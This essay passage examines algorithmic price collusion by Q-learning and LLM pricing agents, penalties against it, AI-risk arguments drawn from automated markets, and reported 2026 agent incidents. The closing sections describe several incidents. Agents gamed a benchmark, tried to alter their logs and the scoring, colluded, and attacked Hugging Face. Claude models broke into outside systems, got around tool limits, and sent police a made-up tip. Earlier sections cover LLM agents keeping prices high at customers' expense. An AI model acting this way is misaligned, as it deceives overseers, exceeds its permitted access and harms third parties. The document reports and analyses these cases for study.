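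To test whether the programs punished price cuts, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both programs had settled at $1.78, the other program dropped its price to about $1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut cost the first program more than it gained.

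The programs also behaved roughly as theory predicts when collusion made no sense. When they had no memory, and so could not retaliate, they priced close to the competitive level. When they put little weight on the future, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse list of 15 prices could explain most of that remaining gain. This is good evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depended on retaliation.

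It does not settle how general the result is. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites later studies in which prices stayed high because programs had explored too little. It also cites another in which the outcome depended on whether a program also learned what it would have earned at other prices.

The most common practical objection is that the programs take too long to learn. At typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take eight years with a new price every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years at the booksellers' pace of one a day. For much of that time, the programs would be charging real customers random prices.

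Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by splitting up trained pairs and matching each program with a new rival. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old rival. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A tenth of eight years is still a long time for a shop, though faster learning methods might shorten it.

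### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt software may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

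In an early version of the work, Assad reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only for stations with local competition. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent when both did. These percentages apply to margins, not pump prices, so a 28 percent rise would add a little over 2 cents a liter for a station that had been making 8 cents.

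The pattern fits tacit collusion better than two other explanations. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. If prices had risen because one seller could change its price faster than the others, a single adopter should have been enough to raise them.

Harrington (2024) notes that one outside developer, a2i Systems, made pricing software that German petrol stations widely adopted. If two rival stations used it, its designers could have influenced both prices, and margins might have risen because of how they built the software. Price records can't distinguish this from two programs learning independently that high prices are more profitable, so higher margins don't show that the programs learned to collude.

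### Language models as sellers

Much of the objection about training time does not apply to large language models (LLMs), because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same two-seller market. Each period, an agent received its costs, prices and results from up to 100 past periods, and its own earlier notes, then set a price. The agents could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars.

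The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first version, and combined profits were close to the monopoly level. The researchers originally used GPT-4, and the results held when they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

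*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker version of the result with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first instructions, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 percent under the second, where the average price was slightly below the competitive price. An ordinary-looking sentence in the instructions can therefore affect whether customers pay a competitive price.

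The agents wrote plans before setting prices, and Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected the prices. The researchers restarted runs from an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of about 4 cents on a product that cost $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

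The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. Under the first instructions, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period charged about 1 cent less itself. Under the second, it charged about a fifth of a cent less. Reactions this small would hardly make undercutting unprofitable, although an average over ordinary price changes could hide stronger reactions to big cuts. The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rivals would not have started.

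### Markets with different sellers

In most of these experiments every seller runs the same program, which is convenient for researchers but unlikely in a real market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers one feature at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
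| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learning program with fixed behavior | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

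Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the researchers' theory had predicted, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow, which seemed to make coordination more stable.

The Q-learning program had only 1,000 periods to adapt to its LLM rival, far fewer than such programs normally need, so a longer experiment might have ended differently. The jump to 36 percent with three sellers could reflect more room for prices to rise rather than closer coordination. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price with two sellers and 46 percent above it with three.

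Lee tested 11 combinations of models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times. The models were the companies' cheapest, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit from monopoly with Anthropic's Claude, 72 percent with Google's Gemini, 24 percent with DeepSeek's model and none with OpenAI's GPT.

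The GPT sellers were not competing, and their average price of $2.62 was above the monopoly price of $2.05. They mostly stayed near one another's prices and drifted upward, losing customers. In 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers failed in a similar way by all staying at their opening price of $3.00. Each then earned less than half of what it would have made under competition. The agents described a stable, cooperative arrangement in their notes, and the prices alone would have looked like extreme collusion.

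Mixing models had no consistent effect. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude captured 92 percent of the extra profit, while markets with one seller of each kind captured 2 percent. Lee concludes that the results depend on which models take part, not on whether they differ. That seems to describe these runs accurately, but none of the individual mixing effects is statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures.

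The Gemini seller set the highest opening price and did the most to keep prices high, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. A regulator that pursued the seller that raised prices would therefore often miss the sellers that profited most.

### Warnings and penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared telling agents not to collude with imposing rules that carry penalties. In their market, two agents decide how much of each of two products to make. The agents often divide the market by each specializing in a different product. Some specialization is normal when firms have different costs, so the researchers counted only the amount beyond what competition would produce.

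The experiment covered 90 markets under each of three conditions, using small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. With no rules, 50 percent of markets ended in severe collusion. With a written ban in the agents' instructions, 44 percent did, which is not a reliable improvement. In the third condition, a separate program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, then suspensions. Severe collusion fell to 6 percent of markets. The threat of penalties was seldom enough by itself, since the program issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 markets.

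Garra tested three remedies in the pricing game, with seven runs for each version of the instructions. Without a remedy, agents given the instructions that favor high prices set prices 57 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 percent, and deducting damages from the profits of agents that overcharged reduced it to 8 percent. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around the two-seller competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the three-seller competitive level. Garra calls the results exploratory, and with so few runs the exact figures mean little, but the ranking of the remedies is plausible.

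The studies disagree about whether telling an agent not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a ban on collusion raised the same model's average score from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale where 4 is severe collusion. The games differ, and an agent may recognize an agreement on prices as collusion more readily than a pattern of firms making different products. A firm cannot safely assume that instructing its agent not to collude will prevent collusion.

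Penalties would be harder to set outside a simulation. Garra's damages depend on the gap between the actual price and the competitive one. The experimenter can calculate that gap from the demand formula they wrote, but a regulator would have to estimate it. A firm with unusually high costs could then pay damages for a price that only reflected those costs.

### Whether blocked collusion returns

If the nearest unblocked strategy applies here, agents that face a penalty for one form of collusion can be expected to move to a similar form that the rule misses. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that a penalty deters collusion if its size, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is at least the extra profit. Suppose collusion adds $100 of profit a round and the chance of a penalty is 25 percent. The penalty must then be at least $400. An agent facing a $400 penalty can respond by competing,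 or it can collude in a way that is harder to detect. If that cuts the chance of a penalty to 10 percent, the expected penalty falls to $40, which is less than the $100 gained from colluding.

The experiment could easily miss the second response, because the monitoring program and the researchers both use concentration and specialization to detect collusion. Agents that found a way to keep profits high without affecting either measure would have counted as a success for the rules. Total profits fell by 16 percent, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for an unknown part of that drop. The paper lists the gaming of thresholds among the things researchers still need to test.

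Garra's measure is better for this purpose because it is the price customers pay, which fell nearly to the competitive level. But the agents could choose only the price, so the game, like tic-tac-toe in Arbital's account, was too small to contain a neighboring strategy. The agents also didn't know how the damages worked, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognized a regulator.

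A direct test would let agents choose several things, such as prices, product quality and which customers to serve. It would penalize collusion in one of them and measure customers' losses separately. There is some reason to expect that agents would use the other options to collude. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. The agents could communicate by means other than prices, and they used those means to collude. Nobody had first blocked another route to collusion, so the experiment suggests what agents do with an open channel but does not show them switching to the nearest unblocked strategy.

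### Speculators that hold back

Traders can collude by buying less than they would if they competed. Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and that every 100 shares they buy pushes the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $1,111. If each buys only 250, the price stops at $105 and each makes $1,250. As with the two shops, each speculator can gain by cheating, since one that buys 375 shares while the other buys 250 makes about $1,406.

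When speculators hold back, other investors lose because those who sell to the speculators get less and the market price stays further from what the share is worth. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this problem for trading programs that learn by trial and error. Fish and colleagues say its main result is that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. They add that Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, raised a similar concern about programs cooperating at other investors' expense.

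The objection about time is much weaker for trading programs. A program that made one decision a second would make 850,000 in about seven weeks of trading days, and one that made 100 a second would need less than two and a half hours. Calvano and colleagues make the same point but warn that their model does not apply directly to trading, because traders usually have less power over prices than shops do. An outsider who noticed the share at $105 could buy it and push the price toward $110, so collusion among speculators depends on few others having the same information.

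### From simulated markets to real ones

The simulated markets leave out most of what makes coordination hard for people. Costs rarely change, every seller sees every price immediately, and customers never learn. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened most when a seller entered and left at random. The profit gain fell below 60 percent, punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut called for retaliation or reflected lower costs.

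Other simplifications probably make collusion look harder than it is. Real firms can buy software from the same company, read one another's public statements, or tell their programs to follow a competitor's prices. Managers can also notice that a high price has worked and keep it.

Fish and colleagues list several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, that already use generative AI for pricing. They also cite research by Adams and others in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. That is weak evidence of collusion, because a firm that gets better at judging what each customer will pay can raise its markup without help from rivals. The German study is more useful because it compares stations that had a competitor with stations that did not.

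### The five questions

The Q-learning programs were clearly searching for a high score and did so well. In about half of the main runs, neither program could have earned more by changing its behavior, given what the other was doing. The LLM agents' behavior was more mixed. Some adjusted prices based on their profits, while the cheap GPT model mostly followed its neighbors. Nobody outside the firms knows how the software at the German stations worked.

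In most runs the programs did what their owners had asked, which was to maximize profit over the long run. The conflict was between the owners' interests and their customers'. A shop owner who wanted to make money honestly might be unhappy to learn how the program was doing it, and in that sense the instruction was incomplete. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, so the owner might not have broken it. But Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so prosecutors may not accept ignorance as an excuse.

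A stronger optimizer would probably do more harm, up to a point. Undercutting is the obvious move, and a program has to look further ahead to detect that it might reduce profits. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut rivals and earned less. But the highest prices in Lee's experiment came from agents that had failed to find the most profitable price. A better optimizer would lower a $3.00 price toward the monopoly level of $2.05, and might well stop there.

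The experiments with remedies come closer than any of the accidents to showing what happens after a fix, because the agents kept playing with the same goal. Penalties worked on what researchers measured, but it is still unknown whether the agents would have found another way to reach that goal in a more complex market.

Outside the laboratory, very little would stop this kind of harm quickly. A price of $1.80 instead of $1.47 looks ordinary, so it triggers no alarm, and it pleases the owner. Customers cannot easily refuse it if the shop across the street charges the same, and repaying thousands of them a few cents each would be impractical. Calvano and colleagues consider pricing programs easier to investigate than human cartels in one respect, because an authority that suspects collusion can demand the program and test it in a simulated copy of the market.

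## How the cases are used in arguments about AI risk

Writers on AI risk drew lessons from automated markets well before anyone used language models to set prices. Their usual example is the 2010 flash crash, which they interpret differently. Some attribute it to a program that followed a bad instruction exactly, and others to many programs that were harmless individually but caused harm together. Skeptics about catastrophic AI risk see a fault that regulators later fixed, while people who study industrial accidents would expect any system so fast and complicated to fail eventually.

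### Bostrom and the literal program

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the crash early in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. He draws three lessons. Simple parts can interact in complicated, unexpected ways. Competent professionals can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, and the program will keep following the instruction after the assumption fails. Safeguards against very fast events have to work automatically, as the exchange's five-second pause did, because people are too slow.

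The record supports the lesson about instructions. Waddell & Reed's program relied on heavy volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, and it kept selling when that was no longer true. But Bostrom's main argument concerns more than programs that follow instructions literally. He fears a machine that searches for the most effective way to satisfy its goal and finds one its makers never intended, such as paralyzing people's faces into smiles because its goal is to make them smile. He calls this perverse instantiation, which is close to what Arbital calls edge instantiation. The execution algorithm did no such search, and it stopped when it had sold its 75,000 contracts. Grossi remarks in his notes on Bostrom's book that the trading programs were fast but not especially intelligent.

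A common objection to Bostrom is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers meant. He replies that it might know this and still pursue the goal it actually has. The flash crash cannot help settle the question, because the program had no way to represent what Waddell & Reed wanted.

Bostrom's point about automatic safeguards has gained support since he wrote. Researchers still argue about whether the pause ended the flash crash, but Citigroup's automatic checks stopped most of a mistaken order in 2022, while its human monitoring did very little. Bostrom, however, has in mind safeguards against a superintelligent machine, which might look for a way past the limits, unlike Citigroup's algorithm.

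Accounts of the crash in this literature often put the loss at a trillion dollars. Grossi and the literature review *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) both give that figure. This is a paper loss, calculated by applying the latest trade prices to every share in the market, including the great majority that nobody sold in those minutes. Investors actually lost far less. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the broken link between futures and shares cost Waddell & Reed at most $230 million. The trillion-dollar loss is therefore very different from the destruction of a trillion dollars' worth of property.

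### Many systems at once

Bostrom's first lesson, about simple parts interacting, has become its own field. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure among interacting AI systems. In miscoordination, agents with the same aims fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different aims cannot reach an outcome they all accept. In collusion, agents cooperate when people would rather they didn't. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

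Hammond and colleagues classify the flash crash under two of these conditions, network effects and destabilising dynamics, and under none of the three kinds of failure. This seems right, because the trouble came from how the programs were connected. Waddell & Reed's program set its selling speed by a volume figure that the fast traders' activity inflated. The two sides were not partners who failed to cooperate or rivals who failed to strike a deal.

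If harm can come from the way programs interact, testing each program on its own will miss some of the danger. The booksellers on Amazon are a simple example, because neither seller's pricing formula could have driven prices into the millions without the other.

It is less clear that AI adds anything new to this. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which uses the same classification, describes multi-agent risks as "qualitatively distinct" from those of traditional software. However, the booksellers' programs were very simple traditional software, and the 1987 futures crash that followed two large sell orders did not depend on a program. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is more cautious, stating that these problems are not specific to AI. The review found no paper mainly about multi-agent safety in its collection of research by AI companies, but notes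 that staff at some of them had contributed to related work. More capable agents might still make these problems worse by interacting in more ways than two pricing formulas can, and the experiments on collusion are the best evidence that they sometimes do.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021), a former algorithmic stock trader, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies automate their management and production because competition rewards it. They trade more and more with one another, until together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The web keeps producing and gradually uses up resources that people need to live.

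Critch calls what drives these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues in much the same way whichever agents perform its parts. He gives wars and economies as obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the essay, says the failure should be explained by the structure of the market as a whole, including monopolies, unions and regulation, and not by the behavior of particular firms.

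One objection is that if every company's AI really served its shareholders, somebody would notice when the company spent resources against the shareholders' interests. The reply is that an owner who noticed and held back would lose business to one who didn't, and production would continue without the careful company.

The flash crash partly supports Critch. Replacing one fast trader with another would probably have changed little, and in the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues the number of crashes depended mostly on how many ordinary traders were left. But the crash ended within minutes, once profit-seeking traders bought the cheap shares. Zillow is a better example of competitive pressure, because it raised its offers partly to catch up with Opendoor. Competition corrected that mistake too, by making it unprofitable, and Zillow's rivals had begun to buy less before Zillow did. Critch's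 story requires harm that doesn't reduce the companies' profits. Tacit collusion fits that better, since customers pay the higher prices and every seller gains.

### The view that these are engineering problems

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should treat AI as a tool, much as they treated electricity or the internet. They expect it to take decades to spread in work where mistakes have serious consequences. They mention finance only briefly, as an example of successful regulation. In their account, new curbs such as circuit breakers followed the flash crash, in which automated trading seemed to have played a part.

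They argue that a company gives a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that takes commands too literally should fail early. In their example, a robot's owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

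Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that people must either trust a system's values or approve its every action. They regard approval of every action as an extreme that either leads people to approve actions without really reviewing them or makes the system lose out to a faster, less safe competitor. They prefer methods in between, such as auditing, monitoring, limiting each system's access to what it needs, making actions reversible, and building in automatic stops.

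Much of the record in finance supports them. Citigroup's trader provided almost no real review, and the bank soon added a limit that would have stopped the whole order. Price bands now cover collapses like the one that took Accenture's shares to a penny.

The cases give less support to the early-testing argument. Waddell & Reed's 9 percent target would have worked on an ordinary day. Tests catch a program that is always too literal, like the robot, but they can miss one whose instruction goes wrong only in rare conditions. Zillow earned more from its home-buying business than it intended in the quarter before it set out to buy faster.

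Institutions also learned slowly. The market access rule was already in force when Knight had its accident, and the SEC later fined Merrill Lynch for violating it by setting limits too loose to have any effect. Narayanan and Kapoor write that where a task needs superhuman speed, people are good at building narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while keeping control of the whole. Knight's router was such a tool, and its staff lost control of it for 45 minutes. Finance could learn this way because the market survived each failure, even when it cost millions or billions of dollars.

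Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their optimism might fail in some situations. Competition could push companies to take risks, though they think regulation can deal with that. One company might be so large that its failure would cause everyone else to fail too. New uses might also spread before regulators could react, although they say this has not yet happened in consequential work. They do not cover military AI.

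Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most deeply with Bostrom about systems that behave well during tests and badly afterwards. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a system from the inside and use other AI to help detect it. Bostrom would answer that a long record of good behavior proves little if the system has a reason to behave well while people are watching. No trading case provides evidence on this question. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to an earlier step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, saying they move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. This criticism is fair because something can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. But oliviahelens thinks their policy conclusions may be correct.

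### Accidents without an optimizer

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that dangerous systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents from time to time, however careful their staff are. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a small failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow's theory explains accidents without reference to goals.

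He adds that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires people on the spot to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to carry out a prepared response at once. Knight's engineers faced this conflict. They looked for the cause and made things worse, whereas an instruction to disconnect first would have saved most of the money.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. The trading pauses of August 2015 are a good example, because a fund that reopened at too low a price could set off another pause when its price recovered.

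Paul Scharre, a defense analyst and former US Army Ranger, applies this theory to autonomous weapons in *Army of None* (2018). His examples include the flash crash and Knight. He worries about a "flash war", in which rival armies' systems respond to each other faster than commanders can follow and turn a small incident into a battle. He points out that an exchange can pause trading for everyone, but no referee can pause a war. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude this setting, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

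Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations" raise the main objection to Perrow. They observed that some complex, tightly coupled systems, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, have remarkably few accidents, and they credit constant training and a habit of taking small problems seriously. Min and Borch think trading firms should copy these practices, but they add that under some market conditions, one firm's careful practices can make the whole market less stable. In the flash crash, for example, so many firms sensibly switched off their programs that hardly any buyers were left. Min and Borch conclude that regulators must also deal with the tight coupling between firms. The slow schedule of Citigroup's algorithm loosened the coupling almost by accident, by giving people time to find the mistake.

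Of the four positions, Perrow's best explains why fixed rules caused so much of the damage in these cases. It explains less about Zillow, which lost money despite having months of slack. It is also of little help in understanding a program that searches for ways around its safeguards. Suppose two independent safeguards each miss one accident in 100. Both will miss about one in 10,000, which may be good enough for accidents. But a program that could make 10,000 different attempts, each with that chance of success, would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. This calculation assumes that nobody investigates the failed attempts, but it shows why safeguards that work well against accidents may not stop a program that searches for ways around them.

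### Markets compared with other settings

Some features of markets make automated failures easier to handle there than elsewhere. Losses can be measured in money, usually within minutes, so they can trigger an automatic limit. An exchange can also halt trading for every participant at once and cancel trades afterwards, at least those made at extreme prices. Outside markets, harm to a patient or a reputation can't be tallied as it happens, nobody can halt the internet, and a leaked document can't be made secret again.

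Trading programs are also much more confined than the systems that worry Bostrom. They choose only a price, a quantity and a time. They cannot raise a limit they run into or persuade a manager to raise it, and they have no model of the people who could stop them. Power Peg kept running because Knight's staff misunderstood it, not because it misled them.

Speed is the exception, because few other settings need decisions in milliseconds. When programs act more slowly, people monitoring them are more likely to notice an error in time.

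### The agent incidents of 2026

A very different case, from July 2026, involved AI agents, which can do far more than set a price. OpenAI was running thousands of them through ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, and intended each to work alone. METR, an evaluation organization, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

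Because of a flaw in the benchmark, many of these agents had impossible exercises. Within hours, the group could produce the expected answer to any exercise without solving it. But the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to make a cheated answer look genuine. Some tried to change the software under test, while others tried to change the records of their actions or the scoring itself. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The investigators concluded that its main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

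The agents were wrong about the check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched it on, and the cheated answers would have passed. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report pointed out that the benchmark's public code included such a check, so the agents' mistake was reasonable.

The first two of the five questions have much clearer answers in this case than in the trading cases. The agents were searching for a passing score, and the harm came from the gap between that score and what OpenAI wanted to measure. The impossible exercises were an ordinary fault, and without them many of the agents would have had little reason to start cheating. But this fault, like the false entry for vinegar in Dantzig's diet, mattered because something was searching hard for a high score.

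The agents also differed from the trading programs on the fourth question, which is about reaching the same result by another route. The agents thought one route to a passing score was closed and tried at least three others, while none of the trading programs did anything similar. The agents' behavior is close to the nearest unblocked strategy, although they only expected the first route to be blocked and did not always try the most similar alternative first.

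The evidence on the third question is more mixed. The investigators thought the agents together achieved things that agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, even over long runs, which suggests that greater capability meant greater harm. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that agents trained to pursue a single objective will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. These agents were ineffective at their own goal but still did harm by breaking into another company's systems.

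The agents' written reasoning also bears on Bostrom's reply about understanding and motive, because knowing what people wanted was evidently not enough to keep most of them from joining the attack. They recognized that it was outside their assigned task, and even unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating research and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

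Unlike a trading program, these agents also reasoned about how someone might check their work. At least a fifth of those whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in altering the records, and about 7 percent had falsified small parts of them. Wherever the investigators could see a motive, it was to fool the automatic scoring rather than a person. This falls short of the scenario in which a machine hides its intentions from its makers. A month before the incident, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

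The attack stopped partly by luck. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that. By comparison, Knight's managers heard from alarmed exchange officials within minutes, because a stock exchange monitors everyone who trades on it. No one had a comparable view of what the agents were doing.

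METR's findings have limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model and had to use other AI models to read most of the material. One of these models described an agent's malicious action too favorably. One LessWrong commenter argued that the result should not count as independent, and another criticized its narrow scope. Even so, the report is far more informative about the programs' choices than anything on the flash crash, where nobody outside the firms has seen the code.

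Anthropic reviewed its own tests that year, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models kept to their assigned exercises, and one stopped after detecting that the target was wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four such incidents in all and nothing else as serious. The size of that search may make such incidents look rarer than they are, because Claude did the closer review and covered only the 9.2 million transcripts that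 showed enough sign of internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released in October, describes a batch of less serious actions. Models exploited a basic software flaw, got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages, and reached data that was supposed to require payment or a token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. These cases may be more useful for the fourth question than the Hugging Face attack, because the models encountered real restrictions and went around them.

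Another case in the same report looks more like a missing constraint. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the police a made-up tip. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions," Anthropic said in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Dantzig's list had the same kind of gap because it set no limit on bouillon. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay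 the police called "unacceptable". Because a small model did this, such harm does not require a stronger optimizer, which might have avoided it.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the July incidents as a containment problem, much as Narayanan and Kapoor might, and argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. His company sells security products, but he has a point, because a properly sealed test would have kept the agents' schemes harmless. Poor containment does not explain why so many agents looked for a way out, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to both security practices and the models' alignment. It also notes that hacking tests favor persistence and working around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of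 times, so agents in ordinary use may behave this way less often. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.
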